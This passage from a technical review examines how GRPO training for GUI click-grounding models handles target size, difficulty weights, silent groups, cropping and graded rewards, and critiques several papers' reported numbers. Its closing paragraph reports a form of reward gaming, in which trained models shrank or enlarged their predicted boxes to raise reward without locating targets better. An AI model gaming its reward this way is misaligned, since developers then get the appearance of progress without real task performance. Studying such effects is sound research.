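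Keeping the division by $\sigma$ matters more in the final recipe than it would with a plain hit reward. GUI-G1-3B's reward adds two graded terms to the hit reward, 0.25 times the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes and 0.125 times a score for how closely their edges agree. When all eight predictions hit a large panel, dividing by $\sigma$ magnifies the small differences in these terms, as in the earlier panel example. The size weight only reduces the panel's weight to a third of the smallest icon's, a much weaker correction than dropping the division.

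Dividing by $\sigma$ can also help small targets here. If eight predicted boxes all miss the 12-pixel icon by between 20 and 100 pixels horizontally, only the edge score varies, and the total rewards differ by about 0.001. The division enlarges that difference enough to affect training. A developer who copied the reward but switched to the mean-only advantage would lose nearly all of this signal, and a weight of 1.5 would be too small to restore it.

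### A one-point gain

Zhou and colleagues tested the weight by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 900 examples, 300 each from mobile, web and desktop data, with eight rollouts per example. These are the results on ScreenSpot:

| ScreenSpot targets | Standard GRPO | With size weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile text | 96.5% | 97.2% |
| Mobile icons | 82.4% | 79.6% |
| Desktop text | 87.6% | 85.5% |
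| Desktop icons | 60.7% | 62.8% |
| Web text | 85.0% | 88.0% |
| Web icons | 68.4% | 73.8% |
| All | 82.3% | 83.3% |

The overall gain is about 13 correct clicks out of 1,272. ScreenSpot has a little over 200 icon questions each for mobile and web, so the model hit about eleven more web icons and six fewer mobile ones. Across all platforms, roughly eight of the extra correct clicks were on icons and five on text. A weight that favours small targets should help icons more than text, but these results are at best weak evidence that it does.

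A difference of this size could easily be chance. If the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points. The comparison is somewhat more precise because both models answered the same questions. However, training runs with different random seeds also tend to differ, and Zhou and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also do not state whether the weighted model kept GRPO's length divisor. Replacing that divisor with a constant gave 83.2% by itself, so if the weighted run included this change, the weight added only 0.1 points.

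The printed mobile averages also appear to be wrong. The average for standard GRPO is 97.8%, which is higher than both the text and icon scores it is supposed to average, and the other two versions have the same problem. The overall scores imply mobile averages of about 90.6% without the weights and 89.8% with them. Both values are possible, so the error seems to affect only the mobile average column.

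Zhou and colleagues also offer some evidence from training. They tracked the proportion of groups whose responses were all correct or all wrong. On easy samples, this proportion was lower for the weighted model than for standard GRPO at first and higher later, as one would expect if low weights delay learning without preventing it. On hard samples, it was lower for the weighted model throughout, which they interpret as better learning. They are probably right if most of these groups were all wrong, but having fewer all-correct groups would also lower the proportion.

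ScreenSpot is poorly suited to testing a weight for small targets, because its targets are fairly large, covering 2% of the image on average. The full GUI-G1-3B model scored 37.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but it also used a different prompt template, reward and length divisor and was trained on 17,000 examples, so its score is weak evidence of the weight's effect.

### Weighting by trial clicks

In *GUI-C²*, Li, Hao and colleagues measure difficulty mainly with the same eight trial clicks that they use to filter the data. Each prompt that passes the filter gets a raw difficulty score:

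$$
\tilde q=0.40\,f+0.20\,g_{\text{dist}}+0.15\,g_{\text{short}}+0.10\,g_{\text{area}}+0.10\,g_{\text{disp}}+0.05\,m
$$

The share of failed clicks is $f$, and $m$ is the share of answers that the software could not parse as a click. The other four terms come from coordinates expressed as fractions of the screen's width and height:

$$
g_{\text{dist}}=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\bar d}{0.20}\Big),\qquad g_{\text{disp}}=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\rho}{0.25}\Big)
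$$

$$
g_{\text{short}}=1-\min\!\Big(1,\frac{s}{0.12}\Big),\qquad g_{\text{area}}=1-\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\sqrt{A}}{0.22}\Big)
$$

$\bar d$ is the average distance from the clicks to the box, counting hits as zero. $\rho$ is the spread of the clicks around their mean, $s$ is the box's shorter side, and $A$ is its area.

The following table works through three made-up cases on a 3840×2160 screen. In the first, the model hits the 32-pixel snap-to-grid icon twice and misses it six times by a few pixels. In the second, it again hits the icon twice, but the six misses land on a similar icon 40% of the screen's width away. In the third, it hits the 200×60 button seven times and narrowly misses once.

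| Contribution to the score | Icon, near misses | Icon, wrong element | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed clicks | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.050 |
| Distance | 0.003 | 0.200 | 0.001 |
| Shorter side | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.115 |
| Area | 0.095 | 0.095 | 0.083 |
| Spread of clicks | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| Unparsed answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The icon scores only 0.037 more than the button on size, compared with a difference of 0.25 from failed clicks. The two size terms can contribute up to 0.25, but they reach zero only for very large targets, such as a panel whose shorter side is 12% of the screen, so almost every ordinary control gets most of the 0.25.

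The distance and spread terms change little with near misses, because their scales are a fifth and a quarter of the screen. They mostly reflect clicks on the wrong element. By this score, a prompt is therefore much harder when the model confuses two elements than when it clicks imprecisely, even if the number of hits is the same. That seems reasonable for grounding, where the two kinds of error need different corrections.

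The raw score then becomes a percentile rank among prompts from the same platform, so that the easiest prompt has $q=0$ and the hardest has $q=1$. Ranking limits the effect of a bad label, since one box mislabeled as tiny among several thousand prompts moves each of the others by at most one place. But ranking within platforms also removes differences between platforms. If desktop screens contain most of the tiny icons, the desktop prompts as a group still get no more weight than the phone prompts.

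### A mild multiplier

Li and colleagues multiply each prompt's policy loss by

$$
\alpha=\mathrm{clip}\big(1+0.4\,(q-0.5),\ 0.9,\ 1.25\big)
$$

where clipping replaces any value outside the range from 0.9 to 1.25 with the nearer limit. The hardest prompt has $q=1$ and gets 1.2, so the upper limit of 1.25 never comes into play. The lower limit does, since the formula would otherwise give the easiest prompt 0.8. Everything in the easiest quarter gets 0.9. The hardest prompt therefore counts 1.33 times as much as the easiest, compared with 3 times in GUI-G1.

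GUI-C² combines this multiplier with the mean-only advantage. The next table gives the size of the update from a group of eight relative to an evenly split group. It assumes hit rewards, equal contrasts, and multipliers of 1.2 for one hit, 1 for four hits and 0.9 for seven.

| Hits out of 8 | GRPO | Mean-only | Mean-only with multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
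| 7 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.39 |

Under these assumptions, the hard prompt has less weight relative to the evenly split one than under plain GRPO, even with the multiplier. If the evenly split prompt ranked in the easiest quarter and got a multiplier of 0.9, the hard prompt's relative weight would rise to 0.58, still below the 0.66 under GRPO. To match GRPO, the hard prompt's multiplier would have to be 1.51 times the evenly split prompt's, and these settings allow at most 1.33 times.

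The hard prompt does gain weight relative to easy prompts, though. GRPO and the mean-only advantage both give a prompt with one hit the same weight as a prompt with seven, and the multiplier gives the one-hit prompt a third more. GUI-C² may or may not favour hard prompts more than GRPO does, depending on which other prompts are in the data.

The table is only a guide to GUI-C², because GUI-C² uses graded rewards. The total reward gives 0.1 for a valid format, up to 0.6 for the click and up to 0.3 for the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes. Of the click reward, 60% depends on hitting the box and 40% falls off smoothly with distance. Under the difficulty score's definition, that distance is zero anywhere inside the box, so all hits earn the same click reward. The overlap still varies among hits, so dropping $\sigma$ is a sensible choice for this reward.

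### A larger gain, on harder screens

To test the multiplier, Li and colleagues retrained the 3-billion-parameter model without it on the same 4,624 examples. Accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro was 46.4% with the multiplier and 43.7% without it, a difference of about 43 correct clicks out of 1,581.

This is better evidence than the GUI-G1 comparison. ScreenSpot-Pro has the small targets that the weighting is meant for, the difference is larger, and only the multiplier changed. If the ranks are evenly spread, the average multiplier is about 1.01, so the gain cannot come from larger or smaller updates overall.

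The size of the gain is not entirely clear. The paper's text gives a relative drop of 4.8% without the multiplier, but a drop from 46.4% to 43.7% is 5.8%. The 4.8% matches a full-model score of 45.9%, as do the relative drops in the text for the four other ablations. Perhaps an earlier version of the full model scored 45.9% and the text kept the old percentages. In that case, the multiplier would have added 2.2 points.

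Li and colleagues report one run for each version. Their test of three slightly different sets of reward coefficients, which scored 45.7%, 46.1% and 46.4%, gives a rough idea of the variation between runs. The effect of the multiplier is three to four times that range. Still, three runs are too few to judge noise well, and it is a little surprising that weights between 0.9 and 1.2 would add more than two points. The crop settings at test time were also those that gave the full model its best score on this benchmark, which may have slightly disadvantaged the version without the multiplier.

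The ablation gives only overall accuracy, so it does not show whether the extra correct clicks were on icons or text, or on small or large targets. Since the score depends more on failed clicks than on target size, the gain could have come from targets of any size that had confusing instructions.

### Wrong labels that look like hard prompts

A wrong label tends to raise a prompt's difficulty score, because a model that clicks the right element misses the labelled box. Weighting can then give the worst data the most influence. *An Efficient Training Pipeline for Reasoning Graphical User Interface Agents* notes that automatic generation of training data for screens often produces misaligned examples, and uses the base model itself to filter them out. However, the base model may also reject correct labels on small icons that it cannot recognise, which are among the examples that weighting is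 supposed to favour.

The harm a wrong label does depends on how often the model hits it. Suppose the box is on the far side of the screen and all eight clicks miss. With a hit reward, all eight clicks score the same, so the label has no effect, whatever its weight. Filtering prompts with an eight-click trial before training would usually remove it anyway. A box around the neighbouring button is more dangerous. The model might hit it once in eight attempts by mistake, so the prompt passes the filter, ranks as very hard, and then trains the model to repeat the mistake. With a graded reward, even the distant box does harm, because clicks that land closer to it earn more.

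The narrow range of weights in GUI-C² limits the influence of noisy samples, which is partly why Li and colleagues chose a mild preference for hard samples. If 2% of the prompts have wrong labels and all of them get the maximum multiplier of 1.2, their share of the total weight rises only to about 2.4%. Under a scheme like GUI-G1's, with a weight of 1.5 for the mislabeled prompts and an average of 0.6 for the others, their share would rise to nearly 5%.

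One simple precaution with size weights is to check the smallest boxes by hand before training, since a few of them set the scale for all the rest. Another is to rescale the logarithm of the relative box size instead of its inverse. In the earlier example, the 3×3 box would then lower the 12-pixel icon's weight from 1.5 to 1.26 instead of 0.75. The button's weight before the bad label would be 0.95 instead of near the minimum, so this version also favours small targets less strongly.

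### Scores that are noisy or out of date

Eight clicks give only a rough estimate of the success rate. For a prompt with a true success rate of 0.3, the standard deviation of the observed rate is 0.16. An error of that size shifts the GUI-C² score by about 0.065, which is more than the effect of the size difference between the icon and the button in the worked example. If one prompt has a true rate of 0.3 and another has 0.5, the harder one will record more hits in about 14% of trials. Li and colleagues include the other terms partly to separate prompts with similar success rates, but those terms cannot correct chance errors in the hit count.

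The scores also describe the model as it was before training, and training does not update them. In the instructions that Li and colleagues published with their scoring code, the user runs the eight-click test once on the base model and then calculates the scores from the saved coordinates. If training narrows the scatter in the click-scatter model from 20 to 10 pixels, the 24-pixel icon's hit probability rises from 0.20 to 0.59. The icon is then a prompt of medium difficulty, but it still has the weight of a hard one.

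This may not matter much in GUI-C², because training lasts for one pass through the data and ranks go out of date only when prompts change order of difficulty. If the model improves on everything at about the same pace, the hardest prompts stay the hardest. The order is more likely to change when the model learns a whole class of targets at once, such as the icons of one program. A developer who trains for several passes could repeat the eight-click test between passes, which would require eight more answers per prompt each time.

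Size weights never go out of date in this way, because the label does not change, but they also keep favouring icons the model has mastered. This is harmless with hit rewards, since a group with eight hits gives no training signal. With graded rewards and division by $\sigma$, the model would keep refining its boxes around those icons with up to three times the weight of a large panel.

### A weight that changes the learning rate

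Weights that average less than 1 shrink the typical update, so part of their effect may be unrelated to difficulty. In the mix of 90% buttons and 10% icons, the GUI-G1 weights average 0.67. Adding the 3×3 box to the data lowers the average to 0.54, so one wrong label would reduce the loss on all the other prompts by about a fifth.

As with the constants discussed earlier, AdamW compensates for most of a uniform reduction in the gradient. The balance between the policy term and a drift penalty depends on where the weight is applied. In the formula of Zhou and colleagues, the weight multiplies the whole objective, so it would also shrink a penalty inside it, while in GUI-C² it multiplies only the policy term. Neither published method used a drift penalty, so this difference matters only to developers who add one.

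Dividing all the weights by their average corrects the overall scale by making the average weight 1. The four targets in the GUI-G1 example would then have weights of 1.68, 1.11, 0.65 and 0.56. The updates would still be somewhat noisier than without weights, because a few prompts contribute most of each average. If all four targets contribute equally noisy gradients, the weighted average reduces noise about as much as averaging 3.3 equally weighted prompts.

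A useful control is to shuffle the weights randomly among the prompts. This keeps the average and spread of the weights but breaks their link with difficulty. If the shuffled weights work as well as the real ones, difficulty was not the reason for the gain. Neither GUI-G1 nor GUI-C² includes such a run.

### Weights that follow the current success rate

Difficulty can also be estimated from the group of rollouts already used for training, which requires no trial clicks and keeps the estimate current. Dividing by $\sigma$ already weights prompts this way, but it favours easy and hard prompts alike. A weight such as $1.5-k/G$, where $k$ is the number of hits among $G$ rollouts, favours only the hard ones. In a group of eight, it equals 1.375 for one hit, 1 for four hits and 0.625 for seven. With the mean-only advantage, the update is then 0.60 times that of an even split for one hit and 0.27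 times for seven.

In large groups, a weight like this has a clear objective. The mean-only update follows the gradient of $p$, so multiplying it by $w(p)$ follows the gradient of a function $F(p)$ whose slope is $w(p)$. For $w(p)=1.5-p$,

$$
F(p)=1.5\,p-\frac{p^2}{2}
$$

Raising a success rate from 5% to 10% adds 0.071 to $F$, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.029. Both changes add the same amount to GRPO's arcsine objective. As with the arcsine, the weighting doesn't change the optimum for a model that can solve every prompt, provided the weight stays positive.

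The weights in HA-DW, from the previous section, also depend on the current group. Its gains in mathematics and coding are the best available evidence for this kind of weighting, though they may not carry over to clicking. Current-group weights are also affected by noisy counts, since they rely on the same eight attempts.

### Showing hard prompts later or more often

A developer can also change which prompts the model sees and when. *CRAFT-GUI* (2025) uses GRPO to train a computer-operating agent on a curriculum, a set of tasks ordered by difficulty. It argues that treating the training set as uniform makes it harder for the agent to adapt its learning. A curriculum can hold difficult tasks back until the model has some chance of succeeding at them. *CRAFT-GUI* also replaces a single coarse reward with a more detailed one, so its overall results do not isolate the effect of the task order.

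Repeating hard prompts is closer to weighting. At a given stage of training, sampling two groups for an icon has the same expected effect as doubling the weight of one, but it is less likely to produce no signal at all. In the click-scatter model, a group for the 12-pixel icon has a 63% chance of being silent, in which case doubling its weight has no effect. With two groups, the chance that both are silent is 40%. The second group requires eight more rollouts, while a larger weight requires none, so repetition makes most sense for targets that the model hits rarely but not never.

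## Getting a signal from targets that are always missed or always hit

A difficulty weight cannot help when the model misses an icon on all eight attempts, or hits a button on all eight and gets the same reward each time, because every advantage is zero. To get a training signal in these cases, a developer has to change which prompts the model sees, how it attempts them or how the reward scores the attempts.

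### How common silent groups are

*VISTA* reports that when all eight rollouts used the same screenshot, fewer than 5% of training samples formed informative groups (those with both hits and misses). Lian and colleagues found a smaller problem when they trained UI-AGILE. Each step handled two prompts, and during the first pass through the data, both prompts got at least one hit straight away in only 61.8% of steps. In the other 38.2%, one or both prompts got only misses, so between 19.1% and 38.2% of prompts would have given no signal. If the two prompts in a step fail independently, the share is about 21%.

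The results differ partly because the UI-AGILE figure covers only groups in which every click misses, while *VISTA* also counts groups in which every click hits. In UI-AGILE, a group of hits usually still gives a training signal, because the reward depends on how close each click is to the target's centre.

The base model matters too. UI-AGILE starts from Qwen2.5-VL, while *VISTA* starts from newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B. Before any training, Qwen3-VL-8B hit the target in 81.8% of a sample of training examples, so many of the groups that give no signal in *VISTA* are probably all hits.

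But accuracy alone cannot explain a figure below 5%. If every click had an independent 81.8% chance of hitting, about 80% of groups of eight would contain both hits and misses. At 94.2%, the accuracy ordinary GRPO reached on the same sample, the share would still be 38%. So the model must hit most prompts almost every time and miss the rest almost every time. *VISTA* notes that coordinates are short strings and that repeated answers to one screenshot are often nearly identical.

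The share also changes during training. Lian and colleagues needed fewer extra attempts in the second pass because the model had learned to hit some of the targets it used to miss. Groups with only hits also become more common as training continues. All-miss and all-hit groups should therefore be counted separately in the training log, since some remedies help with only one of them.

### Filtering out silent prompts

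The simplest remedy is to remove these prompts before training. Zhou and colleagues and Li and colleagues both do so with the eight-attempt test described earlier. This saves the computation that would be used on targets the model almost always misses or almost always hits.

The test works less well for prompts with a low but real chance of success. Suppose the data contain a hundred 12-pixel icons, each with the 6% hit probability from the click-scatter model. Without a filter, about 37 would give a signal in one pass through the data. The filter keeps about 37, but their hit probability is still 6%, so only about 14 give a signal when training samples new groups.

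Filtering also removes small targets that the model could learn to hit later, though repeating the test between passes would restore some of them.

*POINTS-GUI-G* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a less symmetrical filter. It also runs eight attempts per prompt, but keeps only prompts with a pass rate above 0% and up to 75%, so it discards many that are nearly solved. In the click-scatter model, a 200×60 button has a 29% chance of passing this filter, compared with 68% under the ordinary one, while the icons' chances barely change. If the data contain equal numbers of 12-pixel icons, 24-pixel icons and buttons, the 12-pixel icons make up 25% of the remaining prompts, compared with 20% under the ordinary filter. The filter still discards every icon missed on all eight attempts.

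The model may always miss some of those icons only because of how the software prepares the screenshots. Zhao and colleagues first trained on images of at most 2000×2000 pixels but tested without a limit. Raising the limit in training and adding one at test time improved accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by more than 10 points.

### Sampling more attempts

A developer can also keep a hard prompt and give the model more attempts at it. *FDC-Ground* measured how often at least one of several clicks hits the target. With 32 clicks per prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-3B hit 73.1% of targets at least once and Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 77.8%. Both models therefore missed more than a fifth of the targets on all 32 attempts.

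The click-scatter model predicts a larger improvement. Going from eight clicks per group to 32 would cut the share of groups that give no signal for the 12-pixel icon from 63% to 16%. This prediction assumes independent attempts, so it does not apply when the grounding model keeps choosing the same wrong element.

FDC-Ground keeps sampling until a click hits or the group reaches a maximum size, then updates the model on only a few of the clicks. Zeng and colleagues varied the maximum while training a 3-billion-parameter model on web pages, using two clicks per prompt for each update. The accuracies below are for ScreenSpot's web questions.

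| Method | Maximum clicks per prompt | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 66.1% | 3.2 hours |
| FDC-Ground | 4 | 72.0% | 2.7 hours |
| FDC-Ground | 8 | 74.1% | 3.0 hours |
| FDC-Ground | 16 | 76.6% | 5.5 hours |
| FDC-Ground | 32 | 76.1% | 8.8 hours |
| FDC-Ground | 64 | 74.8% | 16.0 hours |

Accuracy stops improving at 16 clicks per group. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to rare bad clicks late in training, when most clicks hit. With a hit reward, a single miss has an advantage of −2.6 in a group of eight but −7.9 in a group of 64. FDC-Ground keeps the two clicks with the largest advantages in either direction, so it will almost certainly keep such a miss.

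### Cropping after eight misses

Lian and colleagues make the prompt easier when the model fails. If all eight rollouts miss, UI-AGILE crops the screenshot around the target and samples eight new ones:

1. The software sets the crop's width and height to 60% of the current image's.
2. It slides a window of that size across the image from left to right and top to bottom. Neighbouring windows overlap by exactly the width or height of the target's box, so at least one window contains the whole box.
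3. It picks a window that contains the box, at random if there are several, and shifts the box's coordinates to match.
4. The model answers the same instruction on the crop. If it misses eight times again, the software crops the crop.

The software makes at most four attempts, including the one on the full screenshot, and skips the procedure if the target is larger than the crop. On a 3840×2160 screen, the crops measure about 2304×1296, 1382×778 and 829×467 pixels. Lian and colleagues chose sliding windows instead of crops centred on the target because a model trained on centred crops could learn to click the middle of the image.

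How much cropping helps with a small icon depends on whether it makes the model's clicks more precise, as measured on the original screen. If clicks always scatter by the same fraction of the image, each crop makes the 12-pixel icon effectively 1.67 times as wide, and its hit probability rises from 6% to 15% after one crop and 35% after two. The chance that the prompt still has no hit falls from 63% on the full screenshot to 18% after one crop and below 1% after two.

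Real models benefit less reliably. In a preliminary test, Lian and colleagues cropped every ScreenSpot-Pro screenshot to a 1024×1024 window containing the target. This raised the accuracy of UGround-V1-7B, another grounding model, from 31.6% to 56.0%, but it still missed 44% of the targets.

In an ablation with a 3-billion-parameter model, the resampling improved performance on ScreenSpot-Pro by 12.4%. Lian and colleagues don't say whether this is a gain in percentage points or a relative gain. If it is relative to a version without resampling and the full model scored 37.9%, the gain is about 4 percentage points.

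Cropping can also make a wrong label more harmful. When the model misses a wrongly placed box eight times, UI-AGILE crops the image towards that box. This may eventually cut out the correct element, so that the model clicks the wrong one and training rewards it. UI-AGILE reduces this risk by first checking its labels with a program that detects screen elements.

### Comparing answers across several crops

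*VISTA* shows the model eight different crops of one screenshot, takes one answer for each, and treats the eight answers as a single group. Each crop is 90% of the screenshot's width and height, and is positioned at random but always includes the whole target. The target therefore looks only slightly larger, but its correct coordinates change from crop to crop.

Suppose a crop's left and top edges are at pixel $(l,t)$ of the screenshot, and the crop is $w$ pixels wide and $h$ high. On the 0–1000 scale, a point $(x,y)$ on the screenshot becomes

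$$
\left(1000\,\frac{x-l}{w},\ 1000\,\frac{y-t}{h}\right)
$$

On the full screenshot, the centre of the snap-to-grid icon is at (400, 50). A crop that starts at the top left corner of the screen moves it to (444, 56). A crop that starts as far right and as low as it can while still containing the whole icon moves it to (333, 8). A model that keeps answering (400, 50) would miss the icon in both crops.

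*VISTA* calculates advantages as in ordinary GRPO, using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all eight answers. It applies the crops to 80% of the training examples, and for the rest it samples eight answers to the full screenshot. The share of informative groups rises from below 5% to around 20%, so about four in five groups still give no training signal.

A group with mixed rewards may also be less useful than it looks. Suppose the model always hits in four of the crops and always misses in the other four, so the hits get an advantage of +1 and the misses get −1. Within any one crop, every answer the model might give has the same advantage. Because the probabilities of those answers must add up to one, the updates that push them all in the same direction cancel out on average. The model learns from this comparison only in crops where it sometimes hits and sometimes misses.

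The other half of *VISTA* does not have this weakness. If at least one of the eight answers hits, the training program adds a ninth, the centre of the target's box in one of the crops where the model missed. The ninth answer gets the same advantage as a hit but does not count towards the mean or the standard deviation. If all eight answers miss, the ninth answer's advantage is zero, so the model does not copy labels for targets it has never found.

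This addition also weights targets by difficulty. The correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 if the model hit the target once, 1 if it hit four times and 0.38 if it hit seven times. The correct answer therefore gets seven times as much weight after one hit as after seven.

### What *VISTA* adds to ordinary GRPO

*VISTA* raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B on ScreenSpot-Pro from 52.7% to 65.8%, but ordinary GRPO accounts for most of that gain. These are the scores on ScreenSpot-Pro for all six models:

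| Model | Untrained | GRPO | *VISTA* | Gain over GRPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 55.5% | 61.5% | 63.4% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.7% | 63.4% | 65.8% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 53.7% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.3% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.2% | 68.3% | 69.2% | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 68.6% | 71.7% | 72.9% | 1.2 |

The gains over GRPO are 14 to 38 more correct clicks out of 1,581. Any one of them could be due to chance, but if the method made no difference and the runs were independent, all six would be positive only about once in 64 times. *VISTA* takes about 25% longer to train for the same number of steps, so training ordinary GRPO for longer might produce part of the gain.

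Two figures in the paper disagree with the table. The text gives the gain for Qwen3-VL-4B as 1.3 points, and a separate table lists the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B at 54.6%. That separate table tests the components on the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training method | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with augmented images | 60.5% |
| GRPO | 63.4% |
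| GRPO with augmented images | 64.0% |
| GRPO with groups across crops | 64.3% |
| GRPO with the added correct answer | 64.8% |
| Both (*VISTA*) | 65.8% |

Grouping answers across crops gains 0.3 points over GRPO with ordinary image augmentation, or about five clicks. Adding a correct answer gains more by itself, which would be expected if many of the mixed groups contain little usable signal. Combining the two works best. A test with different numbers of crops also suggests caution about the benefit of grouping across crops, since accuracy was 64.8% with one or two crops, 64.4% with four and 65.8% with eight.

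The condition on when to add the correct answer matters much more. When the program added it to every group, accuracy fell to 57.8%. In a group of eight misses, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both zero, so the correct answer's advantage is 1 divided by the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This produces an enormous update on the prompts where the model performs worst. Adding the correct answer to every group with a fixed weight avoided these updates but gave 63.9%, slightly less than leaving it out.

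Another experiment replaced the crops with resized copies of the full screenshot, which leave the target's relative position unchanged. A 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 60.3% after 300 training steps to 52.0% after 2,100, while ordinary GRPO ended at 61.5%. *VISTA* suggests that cropping helps because it changes the target's relative position, although the experiment doesn't show why resized images made the model so much worse.

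### Rewards that distinguish between misses

A graded reward can give a signal even when every click misses, by scoring nearer misses higher. Tang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-G2*, do this with a reward shaped like a bell curve over the target. Their model predicts a box, and the first part of the reward depends on the horizontal and vertical distances, $\Delta_x$ and $\Delta_y$, between the centres of the predicted and labelled boxes:

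$$
R_{\text{point}}=\exp\!\left[-\frac12\left(\frac{\Delta_x^2}{\tau_x^2}+\frac{\Delta_y^2}{\tau_y^2}\right)\right],\qquad \tau_x=\frac{w}{2},\quad \tau_y=\frac{h}{2}
$$

Here $w$ and $h$ are the labelled box's width and height, so the curve is narrower for smaller targets. The second part compares two bell curves, one for each box. If $\hat\tau_x$ and $\hat\tau_y$ are half the width and height of the predicted box, it equals

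$$
R_{\text{cover}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\tau_x\hat\tau_x}{\tau_x^2+\hat\tau_x^2}\cdot\frac{2\tau_y\hat\tau_y}{\tau_y^2+\hat\tau_y^2}}\;\exp\!\left[-\frac14\left(\frac{\Delta_x^2}{\tau_x^2+\hat\tau_x^2}+\frac{\Delta_y^2}{\tau_y^2+\hat\tau_y^2}\right)\right]
$$

The square root falls below 1 when the boxes differ in size, and the exponential shrinks as their centres move apart. The total reward is the sum of the two parts.

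Zeng and colleagues use a reward that does not depend on the target's size, apart from a bonus for a hit:

$$
R=\left(1-\frac{d}{d_{\max}}\right)e^{-0.004\,d}+0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{hit}]
$$

Here $d$ is the distance in pixels from the click to the target's centre, $d_{\max}$ is the length of the image's diagonal, and the last term adds 0.5 if the click lands inside the box.

The table compares the rewards for the 32-pixel snap-to-grid icon and the 200×60 button on a 3840×2160 screen. The clicks are off-centre only horizontally, and the GUI-G2 figures are for a predicted box of the right size.

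| Distance from centre | GUI-G2, icon | GUI-G2, button | FDC-Ground, icon | FDC-Ground, button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 2.00 (hit) | 2.00 (hit) | 1.50 (hit) | 1.50 (hit) |
| 20 pixels | 1.28 | 1.98 (hit) | 0.92 | 1.42 (hit) |
| 90 pixels | 0.02 | 1.57 (hit) | 0.68 | 1.18 (hit) |
| 300 pixels | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

GUI-G2 separates near misses on the icon very clearly, but its reward is almost zero at 90 pixels. If all eight clicks land 300 pixels or more from the icon, their rewards are so close to zero that the group provides practically no signal. Because GUI-G2 scales its reward curve to the target, the signal fades at shorter distances for small icons than for large buttons. FDC-Ground still distinguishes between misses several hundred pixels away, whatever the target's size.

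A signal from distant misses can be misleading, though. Suppose the model clicks the same wrong icon eight times, 300 pixels from the right one. With FDC-Ground's reward, the clicks differ slightly in distance, and dividing by $\sigma$ turns those small differences into advantages of ordinary size. The model then learns to click the side of the wrong icon closest to the right one. GUI-G2's reward is practically zero for all eight clicks, so the model doesn't learn this mistake, but it learns nothing else from them either.

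Near misses can also get credit in groups that contain both hits and misses. If one click hits the icon, two land 20 pixels away and five land 1,000 pixels away, the mean reward under FDC-Ground is about 0.43. The two near misses score above that mean, so they have positive advantages. Zeng and colleagues think this pushes the policy in the wrong direction, so in these mixed groups their pruning step removes misses with positive advantages and hits with negative ones. When every click misses, the step does not prune by sign, so the closest miss keeps its positive advantage.

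UI-AGILE gives a reward of 0 for a click outside the target box and, for a click inside it, a reward ranging from about 1.02 at the edge to 2 at the centre. This provides a signal when every click hits, but UI-AGILE also needs cropping because there is no signal when every click misses.

### Testing graded rewards against hit rewards

Tang and colleagues tested their reward on ScreenSpot-v2 by training a 7-billion-parameter model with different versions of it:

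| Reward | ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|
| No training | 88.8% |
| Hit reward | 87.4% |
| 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.5, otherwise 0 | 85.8% |
| Bell curves, but zero for misses | 88.4% |
| Bell curves with the same width for every target | 87.8% |
| First part only | 92.1% |
| Second part only | 90.2% |
| Full GUI-G2 reward | 93.3% |

The full reward beats the hit reward by 5.9 points, or about 75 questions. Setting the reward to zero for misses loses most of that gain, which suggests that the gain comes mainly from the signal from misses. Scaling the curve to the target also seems important, although the result for a fixed width must depend on the width chosen.

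The hit reward's score is suspiciously low. Training with it left the model slightly worse than no training, whereas in *VISTA*, GRPO with a hit reward raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 91.7% to 95.2% on the same benchmark. A better-tuned baseline would probably narrow the gap. Tang and colleagues also report 93.3% when the curve's width parameter is half the box's size, but 91.4% for another setting that is identical under their definitions. Differences of a point or two are therefore hard to interpret.

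The ablations in *FDC-Ground* have a similar problem. On ScreenSpot, GRPO scored 74.4% with a hit reward and 85.9% with the exponential reward, and pruning raised this to 88.1%. But the final score is close to that of the 7-billion-parameter FDC-Ground model, whose untrained version scores 84.7% in the same paper. If the ablation used that model, training with the hit reward lowered its score by about 10 points, so much of the exponential reward's 11.5-point gain may reflect a failed baseline. With another graded reward, based on squared distance, GRPO scored 85.5%, almost as high as with the exponential one.

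Neither ablation tests small targets well, because both use benchmarks with mostly large ones. Zeng and colleagues say they were limited to screens of moderate resolution. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GUI-G2-7B scored 47.5% and SE-GUI-7B, which was trained with a simpler distance reward, scored 47.3%. GUI-G2-7B hit slightly fewer icons (19.6% against 21.0%). GUI-G2's advantage on larger targets therefore did not clearly carry over to small ones, but the two models used different training data, so these results do not show that the rewards are equally good.

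The click reward in GUI-C² has roughly the shape recommended earlier, flat inside the box and falling with distance outside it. GUI-C² does not compare this reward with a plain hit reward with everything else kept the same.

### Boxes that shrink or grow

A model that answers with a box can raise its reward by changing the box's size without getting better at finding the target. Zhou and colleagues trained a model with two rewards. With the hit reward, accuracy rose, but the predicted boxes shrank and their overlap with the labelled boxes fell later in training. With overlap as the reward, the boxes grew and overlapped better, but accuracy fell.

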